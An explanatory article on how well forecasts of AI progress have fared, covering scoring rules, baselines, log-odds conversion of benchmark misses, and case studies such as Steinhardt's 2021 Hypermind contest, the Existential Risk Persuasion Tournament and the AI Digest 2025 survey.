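# How well AI forecasts have done: single benchmarks compared with compute, loss and overall trends

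## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

AI forecasts put numbers and dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as how much computing power developers will use, how well their models will score on tests, and when a model will first do something that only people could do before. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Some come from Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probabilities and receive scores. Others come from surveys of experts, or from superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on earlier questions, usually about politics and economics. Laboratories also predict how a model will turn out before they finish training it. Other forecasts simply extend a past trend on a chart, which anyone can do with a spreadsheet.

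Many people in the field believe that forecasts of broad totals and averages are more accurate than forecasts of a single test. Checking that belief requires building a common unit of error, because some errors are measured in dollars and others in exam points.

### From industry totals to single events

The quantities being forecast differ in how much they aggregate, and compute and money aggregate the most. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. A typical forecast about money is of the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, multiplied by twelve. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, made this forecast in January 2026 on the blog Planned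 Obsolescence. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

Training loss is a model's average error over a very large number of predictions of the next piece of text. Forecasters often see it expressed as perplexity, which is the same quantity on an exponential scale. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. A forecaster might predict the lowest perplexity that any model will reach on a given collection of text by the end of next year. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament in 2019 that included questions about perplexity, and later analysed the results (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

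Some forecasts are of measures that pool many tests of what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, pools tasks in another way. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying them to try, then fits a curve to a model's success rate against that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are and doesn't directly measure how long a model can run unattended. Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026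 the top ECI would rise from 154 to 169 and the longest 50% time horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours.

A still narrower target is the state of the art on one benchmark, meaning the best score that any system has reached by a given date. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of extremely hard maths problems with automatically checkable answers. In a survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

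A first achievement requires only that one system do one thing once, so it doesn't pool results. The standard example is the year an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

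A quantity can be on this ladder and still have little to do with AI. Several compute questions in the Metaculus tournament were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, but Open Philanthropy pointed out that these machines mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is the error of the median forecast. The median forecast from the AI Digest's respondents was that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, or a factor of 1.9. The factor is more useful for anything that multiplies from year to year. However, this measure ignores how sure the forecasters were, and a wrong median is a much smaller fault if the range around it is wide than if it is narrow.

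Scoring a forecast by the percentile at which the outcome fell takes the forecaster's confidence into account. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a benchmark score will end below 35%, a 50% chance that it will end below 50%, and a 90% chance that it will end below 65%. A score of 65% would fall at the forecaster's 90th percentile. One such result proves little, since a tenth of outcomes should land that high or higher. Over many questions the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a cluster above 50 means that forecasters expected too little progress. Open Philanthropy ran this test on the Metaculus tournament, flipping the scale for perplexity, where lower is better. It found no bias across all the questions together, because forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on compute, and the two errors cancelled out.

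Coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside the forecasters' ranges, set against the share they promised. Ten ranges of 80% should catch about eight outcomes; if they catch five, the ranges were probably too narrow. A forecaster could get good coverage cheaply by making every range huge. Statisticians therefore ask for the narrowest ranges that still cover what they should, a principle that *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) applies to economic forecasts. (Metaculus uses the word "coverage" for something else, the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a prediction standing.)

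The Brier score and the log score both grade probabilities given for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, and the best possible score is 0.

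Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the distribution they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule that awards the probability placed on the right answer. For the chance of rolling a six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while a false 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters gain by exaggerating. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the false one.

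The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave 2.3% to what happened and the experts gave 8.6%, nearly four times as much. Their Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 make them look about equally wrong, while their log scores of −3.77 and −2.45 show the difference more clearly. The log score seems the better guide for rare and dangerous events, where the gap between 2% and 9% could change a plan.

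For a numerical answer, the log score is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. A flat curve over the whole permitted range has height 1 and scores 0. If a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly over a fifth of the range, the curve has height 5 there, and they score ln(5), or 1.61, if the true value falls inside. If it falls outside, the height would be 0 and the score infinitely bad, so Metaculus adds a height of 0.01 everywhere, which keeps the score from falling below about −4.6.

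On this scale the crowd averaged 0.701 in the AI tournament, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. These logarithmic scores mean that in the tournament the crowd placed about twice as much probability density on the true answer as a blind guess would have, compared with nearly nine times as much across the site. The gap may be due more to the questions than to the forecasters. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the AI questions might be inherently harder, or might have attracted less careful work.

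### Two baselines

A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of simple baselines on the same question. One baseline, "no change", predicts that today's value will stay the same. Another, trend extrapolation, assumes that the past rate of change will continue, with no further judgment. A forecasting record needs both comparisons because each baseline is far too easy to beat in some circumstances and surprisingly hard to beat in others.

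If training compute grows fivefold a year, a no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of five after one year, and beating it only requires noticing that compute grows. But a no-change forecast is hard to beat for unlikely events and slow-moving variables. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither baseline, which the Forecasting Research Institute attributed partly to the many questions about such events and variables.

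Comparing a forecast with the trend shows how much the forecaster's judgment changed it. Cotra's ECI forecast of 169 was almost identical to the trend, since the index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she forecast 24 because recent doublings looked faster. A forecast of no change would have been about five hours. By February 2026 a new model had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, and she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, so her adjustment had been in the right direction but too small.

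Trend extrapolation requires judgment because somebody has to choose the trend. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended growth of four to five times a year as the starting point for expectations, which compounds to between 64-fold and 125-fold over three years. The choice is harder for the ECI. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The pace for models without that ability was 6 points a year. A fair baseline uses a rule fixed in advance and data that existed when the forecasters answered.

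### Putting different misses in one unit

Time is the natural common unit. If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, a forecast that came out too low is simply the right value for an earlier date, and the gap between the dates is:

years of error = ln(actual / forecast) / ln(annual growth factor)

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, and its true value is five times the forecast. Dividing ln(5), which is 1.609, by ln(4.5), which is 1.504, shows that the forecast was 1.07 years behind. The same fivefold miss would be an error of four years for the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips, which Epoch AI says grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. A miss by a large factor can therefore be a small error in time if the quantity grows quickly. A negative result means that the forecast was ahead of the true value.

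Test scores need different treatment because they have a ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% halves the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 55% cuts them by only a tenth. Log-odds reflect this difference. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, compared with 0.20 for going from 50% to 55%.

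Another reason to use log-odds comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The log-odds of the score therefore equal α(C − D), which is a straight line in capability. If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds, even though the percentage score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

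An invented benchmark illustrates both conversions. The best score is 8% a year before the forecast and 20% on the day of the forecast. The forecaster's median for twelve months later is 50%. The actual score at that point is 70%, after rising at a steady rate in log-odds.

| Forecast | Predicted score | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 50 | 2.23 | 12.0 |
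| Trend in percentage points | 32% | 38 | 1.60 | 8.6 |
| Trend in log-odds | 42% | 28 | 1.18 | 6.3 |
| Forecaster's median | 50% | 20 | 0.85 | 4.6 |

The last column shows how long before or after the forecast's target date the best score on the benchmark reached the predicted level. The best score passed 50% about seven and a half months into the year, 4.6 months earlier than predicted. This forecaster beat both baselines, including the tougher version of the trend, but still underestimated progress.

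Converting a miss into months requires choosing between the rate of progress before the forecast and the rate after it. The log-odds rose by 1.06 a year before the forecast and 2.23 a year after it, so a miss of 0.85 equals 9.6 months of progress at the old rate and 4.6 months at the new one. The compute formula requires the same choice for its growth factor. A comparison between levels must make the same choice throughout, so if the fivefold compute miss above (12.8 months) assumes the old trend, it should be compared with 9.6 months.

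The same error also represents more general progress on a benchmark with a shallower slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A 20-percentage-point error that equals 0.85 in log-odds is therefore 10.6 ECI points on WeirdML and 4.0 on ARC-AGI. With the frontier rising 14 ECI points a year, that is about nine months of general progress on WeirdML and three and a half months on ARC-AGI.

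Errors in the other kinds of forecast are easier to convert into time. An ECI error converts at 14 points per year, and a time-horizon error converts with the exponential formula. For training loss, one can look up when the predicted loss was reached. If a forecast gives a date for a first achievement, its error is already in years. But if it gives only a probability that something will happen by a deadline, it has no error in time and can only be judged by a Brier or log score.

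### How a record can mislead

Forecasts are usually judged on very few independent questions. Even if a forecaster's 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated, six or fewer of ten outcomes will fall inside them about 12% of the time, and that assumes the questions are unrelated, which AI questions are not. The AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents but only five benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that scores on those benchmarks were quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them all. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 55% to 71.7%. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because they are all judged on the same few outcomes.

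That announcement also came partway through the survey, so people who answered later knew more. In log-odds, the eventual FrontierMath score of 40.7% is 3.5 away from 2% but less than 0.8 away from 24%. Cotra answered about a week before the announcement. To account for this difference, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also ranks the 138 people who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's staff, came 41st overall but 8th among the early group.

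People tend to write forecasting questions whose answers look uncertain, so tournaments don't ask about saturated benchmarks, where scores are so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates models. Benchmark questions therefore tend to concern new, hard tests on which scores still have most of their rise ahead, and these will produce more surprises than the average benchmark would. Compute questions often follow a long, well-documented series. This selection alone could explain some of any difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question.

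Even the outcomes used to judge forecasts can be uncertain. Epoch AI raised the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. METR describes time horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it may never be possible to check a forecast of 24 hours reliably.

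## How far off were the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. He ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, usually under a proper scoring rule. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the state of the art on each benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates, with more of the money going to the later ones.

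Two of the benchmarks were for language models. MATH is a set of competition problems for high school students, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two were for vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a model recognises actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies small images that an attacker has altered to fool it.

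### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

A plus sign means progress was faster than forecast. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the ranges had been calibrated and the questions unrelated, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. But better language models raise both scores, so the two misses partly share a cause.

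The MATH result depended on an accident of timing. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and it stayed at about 7% until Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical text, on 30 June 2022. Minerva scored 50.3%, and the question resolved that same day. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and a forecast of no change would have beaten it. Measured in time, the forecast's error was zero months, because the best score passed 12.7% on the forecast date.

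The forecasts for later years show that the crowd underestimated progress on MATH. It had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva nearly reached the 2025 level three years early. If Minerva had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have held up, but the other three would still have been far too low. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. That seems right for the four-year path as a whole, although the well-known comparison of the 2022 forecast, 12.7%, with Minerva's 50.3% is a poor way to measure the error.

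The MMLU miss looks much smaller but is harder to excuse. According to the timeline in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, passing the forecast of 57.1% almost seven months early. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the best score to 67.5% the following March.

Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because robustness to attack is a safety property, and it seemed to be lagging while capabilities advanced quickly. One benchmark is weak evidence of such a lag, especially since the result was within the range forecasters had considered possible. But the result does count against the idea that these forecasters underestimated progress on every benchmark.

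### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he had worked out in an hour with his research group. For MATH, he first extended the past trend of 2.9 points a month, which gave 85.1%. He thought progress would slow after such a large jump, perhaps to 60% of its previous pace, which gave 71%. He then listed the improvements researchers might make and estimated what each would add, which also gave about 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, he raised his own median to 73%.

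For MMLU, he first noted that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science and maths subjects, which make up a third of the test. Using the better model for each part would already give 74.2%. He raised this to 83% to allow for another year of progress, then lowered it to 82% in case nobody published a better language model.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Miss in log-odds | MMLU | Miss in log-odds |
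|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | +0.82 | 67.5% | +1.12 |
| Trend in percentage points | 85.1% | −0.91 | 81.9% | +0.34 |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | +0.25 | 72.5% | +0.88 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | −0.17 | 82% | +0.33 |
| Metaculus median | 74% | −0.22 | about 82% | about +0.3 |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | | **86.4%** | |

The Hypermind medians are from July, and the MMLU trend uses Steinhardt's estimate of 1.2 points a month, starting from Chinchilla's score. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind came last because the MMLU result was far outside its distribution, although he thought its narrower MATH forecast was better than his. Hypermind's forecasters had time to update, since their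 questions stayed open until the middle of August, a month after he had published his reasoning.

The table also shows that judgment helped on MATH, where expecting a slowdown cut the error from 15.5 points to 3.4. On MMLU, Steinhardt's reasoning led to almost exactly the same forecast as a straight-line extrapolation.

Steinhardt's good calibration is only weak evidence of skill, because a record can't fall. The MATH record in July 2022 was 50.3%, so the record the following June had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. Someone who knew only this and spread their probability evenly over that range would have had a median of 75% and an 80% range from 55% to 95%. Steinhardt's median was 73%, and his 80% range ran from 55% to 90%. A uniform forecast of this kind would have put the results at the 39th percentile for MATH and the 58th for MMLU, which is about as good as Steinhardt's 41st and 66th.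 Judging by the percentiles he published, he placed roughly 15% to 20% more probability density near the right answers than the uniform forecast would have. That is a modest gain, and two questions are too few to tell whether it came from skill.

His reasons are more informative than his percentiles. The MATH record came from an OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whose researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4 on maths. Steinhardt afterwards attributed the gain roughly as follows:

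- 8 points came from training the model to write out its solutions in steps.
- 5 points came from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva.
- 4 points came from a better balance between model size and training data.
- 2 points came from more training data overall.
- The model lost 1 point because it had less maths-specific training than Minerva.

He predicted most of these improvements and got their sizes about right. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

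However, the improvement he had the highest hopes for didn't count. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, and Steinhardt thought a better way of choosing could add 8 points and possibly as many as 25. The OpenAI researchers found one that added about 10, but they had trained it on data that the question's rules excluded. With those 10 points, the result would have been almost 80%, at around his 68th percentile instead of his 41st, and he would have expected too little progress rather than too much.

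A similar problem was whether models could use tools. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether the rules allowed this, and one argued that a calculator makes many competition problems much easier. Counting the result would raise the MATH score by nearly 15 points, far more than the gap between any two of the human forecasts for MATH in the table.

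On MMLU, he had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% with five worked examples in its prompt and no special training. He had also expected better prompting methods to help, but the record-setting result didn't use them.

### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The record is less complete for the later dates. Metaculus opened its own versions of the questions in July 2022, with the same rules as Hypermind's. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved that October. *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) closed on the same day and was still unresolved in November.

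Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) concerned the best score before 2025 and resolved at 94.8%. Six months before the last Hypermind date, the record was already 43 points above the crowd's forecast of 52% for that date.

In log-odds, the original MATH forecasts missed by more for later years, by 1.94 for 2022, 2.15 for 2023 and at least 2.82 for June 2025. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for that same June was 88%, a miss of at least 0.91. But the crowd made its forecast in July 2022, after seeing Minerva and with one year less to predict. Most of the improvement could have come from starting at 50% instead of 7%.

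### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group forecast some of the same benchmarks in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they worked through four stages over four months, and that the organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They submitted their last forecasts by 31 October 2022.

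The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later calculated the probability each group had given to the benchmark results. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave the outcomes 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the gap was similar on the olympiad question.

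How badly this reflects on either group depends on how closely the three results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 740, which would be a very poor result. If the same advance in language models produced all three, the combined probability could be as high as 7.2%, the smallest of the three probabilities. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 43 and 21.4%. The results were certainly linked, so the experts' record on these benchmarks is consistent with reasonable forecasts and some bad luck, but the superforecasters' record is harder to explain that way.

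Individual forecasters beat neither "no change" nor trend extrapolation across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", and no sign that they beat trend extrapolation.

This comparison does not apply to AI benchmarks. Most of the 38 questions were about other topics, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. A forecast of "no change" is very inaccurate for a score that is rising by twenty points a year. Although the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole set, the experts were more accurate on AI.

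The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI benchmarks expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimists about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

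### Why were the forecasts too low?

The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, but a better-paid group also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt calculated that the average Hypermind participant stood to earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group's median for 2026 was below the score that Google reached in 2022.

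Effort may matter more for experts than for other forecasters. In 2022 Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd. He had heard at least one person call MATH pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. He changed his mind a year later, after the XPT's experts outperformed its superforecasters. He suggested that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament required numerical forecasts and offered some money for accuracy. Experts who volunteer for tournaments may also know more about forecasting than those who don't.

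Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, which would make anyone's ranges too narrow when a score could jump a lot. Eli Lifland, one of the contest's forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. For MATH, he was 90% confident that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit also doesn't explain why Hypermind's 2023 medians were about ten points below Metaculus's for both benchmarks, and Samotsvety had used a tool with no such limit.

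Anchoring on the current score better explains those low medians. A participant in both contests recalled that Hypermind displayed the current values, and suspected that this lowered less informed forecasters' estimates. The MMLU median of 72.5% is consistent with this, since it was only five points above the record and below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated from models that already existed. Google's Flan-PaLM passed the median forecast in October 2022, more than eight months before the forecast's target date.

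The XPT's superforecasters made a similar error, although they weren't using Hypermind's display. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which raised the record to within five points of 55% at about the time their forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. Some may have run out of time, and the experts may have looked better partly because they had heard about Minerva.

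But anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The Hypermind forecasters expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 52% in four years, which Steinhardt found startlingly bold at the time. They also expected too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, where anchoring on the current score should also have lowered the forecast.

The remaining explanation is real surprise, and there is a good case for it on MATH. Minerva combined several changes. It was a very large model that Google had trained further on mathematical text, keeping the formulas that earlier data collection had often filtered out. It wrote out its reasoning before answering, a method that researchers had only recently begun to use seriously. Generating many answers and choosing the most common one added almost 17 points on its own. In the summer of 2021, the only published MATH results came from older models that used neither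 of these last two methods, so a forecaster would have had to anticipate both the methods and how well they would work together.

Forecasters could have allowed for a jump on MATH without knowing what would cause it. In 2022, Steinhardt's group looked at the history of other benchmarks and found that scores often rise sharply soon after a test appears and then slow down. A reader of his first-year results pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as happened on MATH. The reader thought forecasters in 2021 should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

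## Have benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026 been better?

Year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores were slightly more accurate for 2025 than for 2022, and forecasters were more realistic about their uncertainty. But forecasts for later dates again look much too low. Most of the evidence comes from a yearly AI Digest survey that was open to anyone and from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute.

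### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were asking whether AI progress was about to stall. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

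Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, so typical researchers might have done quite differently.

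RE-Bench, one of the five benchmarks, has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making code run faster. METR gives the starting code a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
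|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

A plus sign again means progress was faster than forecast. The four misses average 0.55, ignoring signs, a small improvement on the average of 0.67 in the first year of the Hypermind contest. But these benchmarks also moved a long way. A forecast of no change from the scores before o3 would have missed by 2.25 on average, and one from the scores after it by 1.38.

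The respondents' ranges were more reliable than those of the Hypermind crowd, whose 90% ranges missed two of four results. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Some of the best forecasters expected too much progress. Ajeya Cotra came third overall, although she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project's staff did well on Cybench, but their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

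### What went wrong on Cybench and SWE-bench

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents left. Some of those with low Cybench forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate the past trend. Many also expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that excels at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published a score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had rebuilt.

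The survey also gave respondents a starting score that was too low. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result. Going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% is a rise of 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% would give a forecast of 71%, so the wrong starting score could explain almost half of the 20-point miss.

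SWE-bench Verified had the opposite problem. Some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3. The organisers later refused to count that score because o3 had made five attempts at each problem, and the question allowed only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. The forecast of 88% is 1.06 higher in log-odds than 71.7%, and the same rise from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. The ineligible score can't be the whole explanation, since other respondents started from 55%.

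Their arguments for fast progress were sensible. Reasoning models are good at coding, labs work hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and found it slightly puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty problems probably weren't the main obstacle, since separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so 88% was a lot to expect from one model with one attempt.

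The Cybench and SWE-bench forecasts were off by about the same amount of time, although the first missed by 20 points and the second by 7. At the pace each score rose during 2025, starting from 45% on Cybench and 62% on SWE-bench, the Cybench forecast was seven months behind actual progress and the SWE-bench forecast was seven months ahead.

### An accurate median from two inaccurate groups

The FrontierMath median was within a point of the result, but it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. People who answered before o3 had a median forecast of roughly 11%, about 30 points too low, and o3 passed that level before the year began. People who answered afterwards had a median of roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. In log-odds, the early group was too low by about 1.7 and the later group too high by about 0.4.

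Most of the later group's error could come from its starting score of 24%, which was OpenAI's measurement of o3. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, scored the same model at 18.7% at most, a difference of 0.32 in log-odds.

Timing also helped the median forecast of 40%. It would have looked too high in mid-October 2025, eleven weeks before the deadline, when the best score on a single run was still 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*.

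The results for RE-Bench and OSWorld are too uncertain for precise comparisons. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that other leading models might have done better. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so respondents had made their forecasts for a somewhat different test.

### The expert panel

LEAP draws on a broader group and asks about dates further ahead. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, technical staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. For numerical questions, participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile.

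In the first survey, in mid-2025, they forecast the best FrontierMath score for three dates. The highest score listed in the question was 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Date | Experts' median | Experts' typical 50% range | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% |

The superforecasters' medians were close to the experts'. The panel's 2025 forecasts are directly comparable with the AI Digest's because both questions covered the benchmark's original three tiers of difficulty and excluded a harder fourth tier that Epoch AI added later. The result, 40.7%, was just inside the experts' range and above the public's range, whose upper end was 35%.

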